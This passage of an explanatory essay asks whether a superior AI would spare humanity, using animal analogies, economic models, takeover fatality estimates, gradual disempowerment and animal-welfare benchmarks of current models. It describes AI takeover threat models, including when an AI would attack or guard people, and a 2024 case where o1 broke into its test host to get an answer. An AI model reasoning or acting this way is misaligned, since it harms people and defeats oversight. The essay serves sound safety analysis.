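- Exit: The AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The first AI therefore takes only part of their zinc, so that they stay.
- Taxation: People have nowhere to go. A patient AI still leaves them enough zinc to make it worth their while to produce more.
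- Credit: The AI has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough for themselves, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more.

In the exit and taxation stages, the AI compares a large gain now with a steady income. Let *S* be what it gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year after people have left or cut production, and *T* what it gets each year if it takes only a share. The discount factor *δ* is the value it places on zinc next year relative to zinc now. Taking a share is at least as good as taking everything if

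*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 10, *s* = 2 and *T* = 6, the AI holds back if *δ* is at least 0.5, meaning it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. Some safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the short term, so they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more likely to take everything at once.

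The credit stage has a similar condition. If trading is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3, it will pay in advance as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 3/5 as much as zinc delivered now.

What has happened to animals fits parts of this model. Farmers keep enough breeding stock to have animals next year, just as a patient AI would leave people enough to keep producing. Passenger pigeon hunters had no such reason to hold back, because other hunters would have killed any birds they spared.

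The model depends above all on people continuing to produce things worth taking. Thompson suggests they would, because an AI might have better uses for its processing power than mining zinc. This argument from comparative advantage has the same gap as before, since the AI could take the mines and the land that feeds the miners and put machines there instead. After taking everything, it would then get whatever the machines produce rather than 2. If they produce 5 a year, the AI holds back only if *δ* is at least 0.8. If they produce 6 or more, no amount of patience protects people. Patience could even harm them, since building the machines uses resources now and brings benefits later.

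The threat to stop producing has the same weakness, and it also requires people to act together. An AI could offer better terms to people who kept working, or hurt those who refused. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some protection against it, but that trading does not make people without such protection any safer.

Thompson treats slavery as a form of taxation and argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and heal its slaves if this raised their output over time, and would avoid pointless cruelty. But cruelty can also be profitable. Streetcar companies often found it cheaper to work horses to death than to keep more of them, and broiler companies make money from birds that go lame. So Thompson's argument rules out less suffering than it first seems to.

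Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People might offer it something in exchange for stopping, and the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to make such a deal. But they would need to have something the AI wanted, which would be hardest with an AI that needs nothing from them.

The model does show that an AI far stronger than people, and indifferent to them, could still have reason to leave them alive and productive. That reason lasts only as long as replacing people costs more than keeping them.

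### How much paid work can AI agents already do?

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis to measure directly how well they can substitute for human workers. Its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and count how often the AI's work is at least as good.

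When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent matched professionals on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about 6. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. It still fell short on most projects, and the index covers only work that people can do on a computer.

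Employers seem to have begun to respond to AI agents. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) analysed 34.8 million American job advertisements from listed companies and measured each company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with their weekly use. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, and 3.2% lower over nine. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and companies whose shares move with AI use may differ in other ways, but Tsyvinski found support for the measure in what companies told investors about their use of AI.

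AI also creates work for people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies gain if people see AI as good for freelancers, but the finding is plausible, since machines often raise demand for the tasks they can't yet do.

Rising demand of this kind may not last. In *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse. Demand for horses followed a similar course, growing through the age of steam and then collapsing.

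## Would an indifferent AI leave room for people?

An AI that had no use for people might still leave them alone. People have no use for most wild animals, yet many survive on land nobody wants. An indifferent AI would pursue its own aims without caring whether people lived or died. It might displace people in the process, kill them because they threatened it, or ignore them while they lived on whatever it left unused.

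### Would an AI take the resources people live on?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity as a side effect. It could finish its own work sooner by using the energy in living things and in the sunlight that keeps them alive. The rest of the Solar System holds far more energy, but the AI could use that and Earth's too. In Soares's view, it would take Earth's resources as long as they were worth more to it than the effort of collecting them. Farmers drain marshes for the same reason, even when they already have other fields.

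Some people reply that a superintelligence would hardly need Earth when the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky accepts that Earth's share of the Sun's output is tiny. Earth has a radius *r* of 6,371 km and orbits at a distance *d* of about 150 million km. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius *d*, and Earth intercepts a disc of radius *r*, so its share is

π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *r*² ÷ 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

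That is about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would not miss $77, but a stranger who asked for it would probably not get it, because being able to afford a gift is not a reason to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about ants in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Few people put out sugar for the nearest anthill, though it would cost them almost nothing.

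Both comparisons involve withholding a gift, whereas Earth already receives its sunlight. Ants do well without people giving them sugar, and usually lose their nest only when someone digs or builds there. The argument therefore depends on whether the AI would build something that blocked Earth's sunlight.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an indifferent AI would use the Sun's energy for itself. The obvious way to do this is to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch most of its light. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart for materials in about 31 years. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. An AI that left Earth for richer resources could therefore end up using the Sun, the resource people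 need most.

Leaving a gap for Earth would take some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than Earth, so they would keep drifting across the gap. Their waste heat could also overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. The gap would have to be wide, too, because the Sun is much larger than Earth. For people to see the whole Sun past a swarm at Mercury's distance, about 14 millionths of the swarm would have to be clear at any moment. That is about 30,000 times the share of sunlight that reaches Earth, although collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth. The AI would still give up very little, but it would have no reason to do so if it placed no value on people.

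### What would make it cheaper to leave Earth alone?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares's post that the main drawback of sparing people, for the AI, would be delay. Keeping Earth habitable would slow its industrial expansion, setting it back by perhaps a month. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so the AI would reach fewer of them if it started later. If the number within reach shrinks over roughly ten billion years, a month's delay would put about one hundred-billionth of them out of reach.

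In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt also puts the delay at probably less than a month. He guesses that if AI systems seized power against their developers' wishes, about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. These odds are much better than Soares's, but Greenblatt agrees with him that everyone would die if the AI had effectively all the power and no motive at all to keep people alive. His estimate is lower because he thinks an AI would probably have some small motive to do so, either its own or one that others gave it.

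Competition could make even a short delay dangerous for an AI. Christiano thinks war between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason people would die. Expanding a few days sooner would barely benefit AI systems as a group, but it could let one of them win a war. An AI that stopped to protect farmland might lose to a rival that didn't.

The economist Noah Smith doubts that a superior AI would want everything. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes his argument that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself content with what it had. He also notes that people in rich societies have begun to spend more on services and less on additional goods. That shift is weak evidence of restraint, since rich countries still do much of their damage to wildlife abroad, through imports.

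Yudkowsky argues that companies would keep building AIs even if they made one that was easily satisfied. If an AI escaped to the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Training an AI to solve hard problems also rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was told to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, started the program and had it output the answer. A lazy AI might also build a more energetic one to do its work.

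Yudkowsky's point about companies is convincing as long as many of them are free to build AI, because a single system with unlimited aims could use up the sunlight. It is less convincing if the first superior AI has limited aims and can stop other AIs from pursuing larger ones.

Smith also suggests developing space sooner, so that people and machines compete less for Earth. Machines cope with space far better than people do, and several companies are already trying to put data centres in orbit. Access to space could help most in the early years, when an AI would otherwise have to build on Earth and might use the oceans for cooling. It could also protect people permanently if the AI's wants were large but limited, though not if it always wanted more. One per cent of the Sun's output is about 22 million times what reaches Earth, and an AI could collect that much without shading the planet.

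### When would people be a threat worth removing?

Soares gives a second reason why an indifferent AI might kill people. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all forever.

Christiano thinks this applies mainly to weaker AI systems, because a very powerful one could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the risk from people to less than one in a billion. Another reader of the post added that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

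The danger therefore changes as the AI grows stronger. Suppose an AI values its whole future at 1,000 and compares the losses it can expect from three policies:

| | Attack people | Leave them free | Guard them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 500 | 100 | Not yet possible |
| Stronger AI | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Dominant AI | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The weak AI waits because attacking gives it a 50% chance of losing everything, while leaving people free gives it only a 10% chance of losing everything to them. The stronger AI attacks because it would probably win and people could otherwise switch it off or build a rival. The dominant AI also does slightly better by attacking, because guarding people takes resources every year, while killing them takes resources only once. But the difference is just 0.001, so almost any reason to keep people alive would reverse the decision.

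An AI could also remove the threat without killing anyone. People need advanced chips and large data centres to build a rival, and only a few companies can make the chips. An AI that controlled the chip factories would face a much smaller threat from everyone else. This might take fewer resources than a war, though people would lose whatever else they used the chips for.

People would become more dangerous to an AI if it began to displace them. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that they would fight back instead of dying passively as industry spread, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. This is plausible if people notice the danger while they still have working weapons. Their resistance could deter an AI that was unsure of winning, but it would give a stronger one a reason to attack people it might otherwise have ignored.

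Greenblatt guesses that even if industrial expansion did not wipe people out, AI systems would kill about a quarter of them while taking or keeping power. He calls the topic very speculative, but by his figures the struggle for control could be nearly as deadly as the loss of habitat.

A superior AI would presumably judge the danger from people more accurately than Tasmanians judged the danger from thylacines, but that would protect people only if they were harmless.

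### Could people live on what an AI economy leaves unused?

City pigeons survive without deliberate help because people drop food and build ledges. To live like this beside an AI, people would need leftover resources they could reach and use, air and temperatures that suited them, and an AI that tolerated them.

A superior AI might waste less than people do, because cheap robots could collect scraps that nobody now bothers to pick up. But its economy could also be much larger. If it produced a thousand times as much as today's economy and wasted 0.1% of its output instead of 10%, it would still waste ten times as much as people do now.

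Most of an AI economy's surplus would be no use to city animals such as pigeons and rats. It might leave behind heat, scrap metal and spare electricity, none of which they could eat. Cities suit rats because rats, like people, eat grain and meat, drink fresh water and need to keep warm in winter, so a kitchen that suits a family also suits a rat. Machines do not need food or air, and although many data centres use water for cooling, other fluids can do the job.

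People could do more with such leftovers than rats could, because people know how to turn electricity into food. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops under lamps turned 1% of the electricity into food, each person would need 10 kilowatts of electricity, and eight billion people would need 80 terawatts, about four times the world's current energy use. An AI confined to Earth might notice the loss, but one with a Dyson swarm would lose about two parts in ten trillion of its supply. People would also need land, lamps, fertiliser and access to the electricity.

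Breathable air and a livable temperature could be harder to secure. Oxygen and moisture corrode many machines, so an AI might prefer an atmosphere without them. If its machines used fusion or another source that added to the energy Earth already gets from the Sun, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 0.7 °C at 60 times the world's present energy use. At 600 times, the warming would be about 7 °C, which would be disastrous for farming. An AI might instead want a cold planet, where machines are easier to cool, but that would be no better for crops.

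*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how these conditions could fail without anyone intending to kill people. In its story, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate both work and politics. Solar panels and other machine infrastructure earn landowners more than crops do, so the food supply shrinks. Pollution that does not harm machines rises to levels that poison people. Some people revolt, and the robots kill them "as pests". Most of the others starve within a few years of the end of farming. Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and governments could prevent it by protecting farmland while they still had the power.

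A superior AI also might not tolerate people. Rats survive in cities even though people don't tolerate them, but people would be easier for the AI to count and catch than rats are for people, and people breed far more slowly than rats. The AI might still ignore a small group that used few resources and stayed out of its way.

An AI could also remove the surplus by accident, as people did with the house sparrow's oats, if it improved its recycling or moved its factories into space. People are most likely to find a usable surplus in the early years, while machines still share their cities and much of the economy still makes things for human customers. To live on that surplus for centuries, people would need the AI to keep producing air, warmth and usable energy as by-products.

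### Could people lose their influence without an attack?

People could also become marginal even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. If AI took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if nobody changed the constitution.

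In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies that replaced workers with AI would cut costs, and those that refused would lose business to them. As people earned less, they would have less to spend, and companies would gain more by serving AI systems and their owners.

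Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. If people's income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would be richer, but their share of spending would fall from 100% to 2%. If buyers with the other 98% outbid them for land and energy, people might be unable to afford food. This would be absolute disempowerment, and people would have lost their habitat through ordinary sales.

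Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, but they would then depend less on their citizens. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing people's work and spending. A general strike that halved those taxes would cost it 40% of its revenue. If AI companies paid 95% of all taxes and people paid 5%, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which often pay less attention to their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it had a stable democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still staff their own police and army.

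The police and army matter because their members can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not depend on their consent, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others, since companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

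Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes the problem worse. People who saw their jobs and influence disappearing would organise, and some would fight. Their reaction could slow or reverse the spread of AI, or split the world into countries that adopted it at different speeds. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superior AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the opposition could still lose, as handloom weavers did in early nineteenth-century Britain when they smashed the machines that were replacing them.

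*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the risk of gradual disempowerment at about a tenth of that of either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI shared human aims, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every transfer of control is a loss. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AIs that each serve their own company or government, which can harm people in general even if every system is obedient.

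According to the same critique, people could deal with these problems as they emerge. They have often done so with earlier technologies, for example by passing factory laws after machines began injuring workers. Those workers could strike, and many later gained the vote, so employers and governments had to take them seriously. Waiting is riskier with AI because, as the problem grew, people would lose much of the power they needed to correct it.

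## Would a superior AI care enough to protect people, and would that be a good life?

If people could no longer restrain a superior AI, they could not make it look after them and would have to hope that it wanted to. Mountain gorillas and pet dogs already depend on people's goodwill in this way.

### How little care would be enough?

An AI that cared about people only a tiny amount could still keep them alive if it controlled enough energy. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly twenty times the world's present energy use. Growing food for eight billion people under lamps would take about 80 terawatts. A trillionth would not be enough to keep the planet lit, because Earth receives about 450 times that much sunlight, but a billionth would be twice what Earth receives.

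In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that an AI might well have this much kindness, by which he meant a willingness to spend something on helping weaker beings get what they themselves want. He thought people would give much more than a millionth of their resources to such help. A millionth of the world's economic output is a little over $100 million a year, and people spend far more than that on nature reserves and animal shelters.

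Humans are only one case, but Christiano saw no reason to think they are unusually kind for intelligent beings. He argued that minds with many different preferences have many chances to include some kindness. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent motives, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of including concern for the weak. The chance that at least one does is 63%. If instead either all the motives include it or none do, the chance is only 0.1%. Christiano added that training would be unlikely to remove a trace of kindness too small to affect performance. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being considerate, whereas nobody was trying to make humans kind as they evolved.

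Soares replied that caring about people in the way they would want is a narrow target. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, with results that only the most careful people would survive. An AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up. Soares guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. People who care about others also have ideas about how those others ought to be, and an AI that cared about people might have much stranger ones.

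Christiano thought this made the target look narrower than it is. He argued that if people tried to help creatures who could speak, and the creatures hated the help, most people would try something else. An AI would not need a complete theory of human good to see that people don't want it to kill them. Soares partly conceded, and came to think it more likely that an AI would keep people alive and alter them instead of killing them all.

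Christiano has the better argument about survival, since almost any concern for what people want would include keeping them alive. Soares's point applies more to how people would live. Christiano still estimated a roughly 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, largely because of war and rapid industrial growth.

How much an AI would have to give up to protect people also depends on timing. An AI that already had a Dyson swarm could easily spare a trillionth of the Sun's output, but one still confined to Earth would have to give up much of what it had so that people could keep their land. A slightly kind AI could therefore do most of its damage early, while protecting people still required a large sacrifice.

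### Kindness alongside factory farming

A small amount of kindness protects a group only if nobody has a stronger reason to harm it. Most people would prefer chickens not to suffer, but they also want cheap meat, and they spend far more on meat than on protecting farmed animals. Christiano accepts that people kill cows when it helps them achieve something else, but he claims they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

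If a superior AI had little use for people, wild animals would be a closer comparison than chickens. But wild animals also lose out when people want their land, so to protect people, the AI would have to care about them more than about whatever else it could do with the space and energy they need.

### Is the wish to preserve nature a human accident?

People protect some wild animals because they want to preserve nature, and an AI might want to preserve people for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the wish to preserve nature is an accident of human psychology, and they expect an AI to develop strange desires of its own.

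They also argue that an AI with a humanlike wish to preserve things might not be good for people. Humans campaign for pandas but let the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and many would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. With better technology, people might alter screwworms to stop them eating living animals. An AI that found some human states of mind equally repellent might breed people who could not feel loneliness or enjoy music.

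In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI would keep people alive out of curiosity. They argue that an AI could learn about the world without feeling anything like fascination, much as chess programs win without any desire to win. An AI that did value interesting minds could probably design more interesting ones than ours. One that valued its own history might keep only a digital record of humanity. The most plausible way they see for humanity to live on is for distant aliens to buy a copy of that record and run digital people in a kind of zoo.

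The examples of pandas and frogs support their second argument, because people's other tastes strongly affect which animals they protect. Their first argument, a prediction about training, is less certain. AI systems learn from a huge amount of text in which people value human life, including its loneliness and music, whereas humans had no comparable training on what frogs value.

### Would greater understanding bring greater kindness?

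*Are We Their Chimps?*, an essay by someone who works on AI, predicts that a sufficiently capable and knowledgeable AI would identify with people. It would see them as its precursors, much as people see chimpanzees as relatives, and it would share memories with them through conversation. Capable systems also tend to preserve themselves, so an AI that identified with people would preserve them too. The essay mentions Jane Goodall, who spent decades studying and defending chimpanzees, and suggests that most people do less because their attention is limited, while a superintelligence would have much more to spare.

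Optimists can add that as people became richer, they began to protect more kinds of animals. But several readers of the essay were unconvinced. One pointed out that top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. Another wrote that people would happily trade away chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and freedom for things they care about more.

The history of chimpanzees mostly supports the critics, since people have protected them much better in American laboratories than in African forests. Limited attention may explain why people forget about chimpanzees, but not why people who know about them still clear their forests. An AI with unlimited attention would still have to decide what to do with each piece of land.

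One reader quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares about humans alone. People seem to understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he suspects that empathy for animals arises because sharing circuits is efficient. An AI might develop something similar. But understanding pain also helps in causing it, and empathy has not stopped people from building broiler sheds.

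An AI might also spare people out of caution about its own future. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) proposes that a superintelligence might treat weaker beings as it hopes a still stronger successor will treat it. Van Belle is highly confident in this principle but offers no evidence for it, and is just as confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above people's. People who expect a superior AI are in a similar position with respect to animals, and they have not generally stopped eating chickens. For the principle to work, the successor would also have to know how the first AI had behaved and care about it, or reason in the same way.

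### What do today's models say about animals?

Nobody can yet test how a far superior AI would treat people, but researchers have tested how current language models judge the treatment of animals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that favoured human uses of animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. In line with Western custom, they condemned 49% of the statements about fur but only 28% of those about meat.

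The same researchers gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had already used with people. When one boat carried a human and another carried up to 100 dogs or pigs, the models nearly always saved the human, and did so more consistently than American adults. In a second set, one dose of medicine could go to either a human or a chimpanzee. When the two had equal mental abilities, no model favoured either. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven models favoured it. Human participants favoured the human in every case.

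This second result could be bad for people, because an AI that valued beings according to their mental abilities would put people first only as long as they were the most capable, and it could rank itself and other AIs above them. But the dilemmas drew attention to mental ability, and the models may have responded to whatever trait the question emphasised.

Developers can change such attitudes with little training, at least on tests. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* (now called ANIMA, according to *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* (2026)) scores answers on 13 criteria, such as whether they consider animals' interests and admit uncertainty. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65. A small Llama model scored 0.555, but training it on 3,000 artificial documents raised its score to 0.723, the highest of all. When one of the developers showed models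 the marking criteria, they scored nearly 100%. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (2026), Luong, Chen and colleagues criticise earlier tests for relying on single, explicit questions, and use conversations in which a user pushes back.

### What do the models do?

Models often behave worse towards animals than their answers suggest. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for enthusiastic customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Random choice would have avoided harmful outings, such as bullfights and elephant rides, 65% of the time. The best model avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the worst two about 19%. When the instructions described the travel company as caring about people, animals and places, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, or 48 on average.

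The low scores do not prove indifference, because the researchers made the harmful outing the closest match to each request. They also had no figures for human travel agents, who might have booked the same trips. The models did better on activities where public coverage focused more on animal welfare. They avoided harm in 83% of bookings for a dolphin swim in Hawaii but only 1% for a marine park in Orlando. This is tentative evidence, from only 13 scenarios, that the models' concern for animals follows public discussion more than any general principle.

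*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a second test, measured whether AI models would use extra fuel to spare animals. Nine models directed tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 more units out of about 200. All the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. One version of the instructions told the models that their morality would count towards the team's score, without mentioning animals. The table shows how often five of the models drove over an animal.

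| Model | With the morality instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Models could spare animals without reducing the harvest. GPT-5.6 Terra delivered its largest harvest while killing only 3 animals in 712 encounters. But the effect of the instruction was fragile. Adding four lines about how to drive the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from about 4% to 39%. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farm animals partly because they are valuable property, though some of the wild species could also count as pests.

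In about a fifth of encounters, the model could go around the animal without losing anything. Even a trace of kindness should have been enough to save the animal in those cases, but without the morality instruction, three of the models in the table drove over every animal they met. This counts against the idea that models trained on human writing will always retain some kindness. However, no real animals were at risk, and some models described the task as a game. Many kind people run over animals in video games, so the models' behavior here may not show a lack of kindness.

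These tests tell us only a little about far stronger systems. They show that current models have absorbed some concern for weaker beings, as Christiano would expect, but that a few words can switch it on or off. A superior AI acting on its own would have no human operator to remind it about morality. More capable models were not reliably kinder in the farm game, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate. When researchers told two Claude models that the treatment of animals would affect their score, both killed fewer than 1% of the animals they met. A more capable system might work out what the researchers were measuring without being told, so a good score would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it had real power over people.

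### Would a kind master be enough?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers took control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow starts from this remark and argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster, because people would be slaves even if the AI treated them well.

The argument relies on Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. On that account, a democratic government can tax its citizens without dominating them, because they can challenge its decisions and remove it. An AI could consult people before it acted, but Sparrow thinks that would not be enough unless they could also stop it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to stop it. People would therefore be unfree even if the AI never wanted to harm them.

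Developers might try to build an AI that was incapable of acting against human interests. Sparrow doubts that they could, and points out that permanently locking in an AI's motives would also lock in any mistake about what those interests were. He concludes that people have strong reason to stop research that could lead to superintelligence.

Sparrow also expects dependence to affect people's behaviour. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, but people who lived at an AI's mercy would have reason to keep pleasing it, as dogs please their owners. This harm might fade if the AI proved kind for many generations, though people, unlike dogs, would still know that it could overrule them.

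Many people already live under governments they cannot vote out, but dictators grow old and need soldiers and officials who may turn against them. A superior AI might have neither weakness. Several AIs could perhaps check one another, so that none had unlimited power. That would protect people from any one AI, much as the law protects a dog from its owner, but people would still depend on the AIs as a group.

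### Could people say what they wanted?

Even an AI that wanted to obey people might not know how to serve them. Conitzer illustrates this with humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed more of them on vast farms and release them beside the ant colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

Stricter rules cause other problems. In one story, humans may take only actions that ants can understand. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse. In another, humans may change anything except the ants' way of life. They guard the ant hills with laboratories on Mars and across the galaxy, but the ants never get the chance to live anywhere else. Finally, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would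 want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them travelling at nearly the speed of light.

People could give much better instructions than ants could. They can ask for health, safety and a say in decisions without knowing how an AI would provide them. They can also ask it to explain their options, though an AI that chose how to explain them could influence what people choose. Conitzer accepts that the gap between people and AI may be smaller than the gap between ants and people, but doubts that people could learn to understand everything a superintelligence might do. His stories are most worrying for choices that would change human life in ways nobody has imagined. For ordinary needs, such as curing a known disease, human concepts are probably good enough.

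### The Shepherd Test

In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose judging an advanced AI by how it treats weaker agents. Their Shepherd Test assesses whether the AI cares for those agents, controls them, uses them for its own ends, and can give moral reasons for its behaviour. They suggest trying it with a household robot in charge of a simple cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet. The household robot's reward would depend only on how well the home ran, so researchers could see whether it helped the others, restricted them or let them break down.

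In the formal version, an AI gets four scores between 0 and 1. To pass, it must score well above 0.5 on each of using weaker agents, controlling them and preserving itself, and its score for care must fall within a set range. The moral reasons have no separate score.

If the range for care runs from 0.3 to 0.6, an AI that scored 0.9 on use, control and self-preservation and 0.4 on care would pass. An AI that scored 0.1 on use and 0.9 on care would fail, although most people would much rather live with the second. The test therefore measures how closely an AI's behaviour resembles human treatment of animals, not how safe it would be for people. Bouneffouf and colleagues also say that an AI that passed would recognise and avoid the danger of domesticating humans, but the four scores don't guarantee this. The household experiment would be more useful without the pass mark. Watching how an AI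 treats weaker machines could reveal something about its character before it has power over people.

### Could life under a benevolent AI be better?

Singer cares less than Sparrow about who is in control. In a podcast remark quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare*, he says that what matters is whether a superintelligent AI is benevolent and wants to produce a better world. Human interests would count in that world, and Singer thinks the outcome would be good even if the interests of animals or AIs sometimes outweighed them. Brian Kateman, who wrote the article and campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, agrees. He fears that an AI under human control would make factory farming larger and more efficient, and in that case human control might not be safer for animals such as broiler chickens.

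People could also gain a great deal from a benevolent AI. It might end malaria, which kills about half a million children a year, and many other causes of early death. It could also give people more control over their daily lives. A labourer who no longer had to work to eat could choose how to spend the day, where to live and whether to study. Pets are a poor guide here because owners decide whether most pets breed and where they may go, whereas a benevolent AI could leave such choices to people.

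The disagreement affects how much risk people should accept. Suppose an average human life has a welfare of +5 today, and would have +9 under a kind AI and −5 under an AI that turned out badly. Someone who cared only about average welfare should accept AI rule if the chance of a bad outcome was below 29%. If living under domination made every life worse by 2 points, the limit would fall to 14%. If the loss were 4 points or more, even a kind AI would be no improvement.

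Whether a benevolent AI would protect people also depends on what it values. One that tried to maximize total welfare might decide that happy digital minds were a better use of energy than people. If each of those minds needed 100 watts, the 10 kilowatts that could grow one person's food under lamps could run 100 of them. An impartial AI might then let humanity die out, by the same reasoning that allows a farmer to replace one happy pig with another. People who want to survive need an AI that cares about them in particular, or at least respects their wish to go on living.

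Conitzer connects this to whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might be better than people at discovering them, which would be a reason to trust its judgement. But it might not act on what it found, and people might not like the answer. Conitzer imagines that the right thing to do is to fill the universe with a society of lizards and let humanity gradually go extinct.

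People who handed power to an AI might also never get it back. If they kept control, they could still hand it over later, once they had better evidence about how the AI would behave. This favours waiting, even for those who share Singer's hopes, provided that people can keep control in the meantime. The delay would be worst for people with diseases that a benevolent AI could have cured, since many would die before it came to power.
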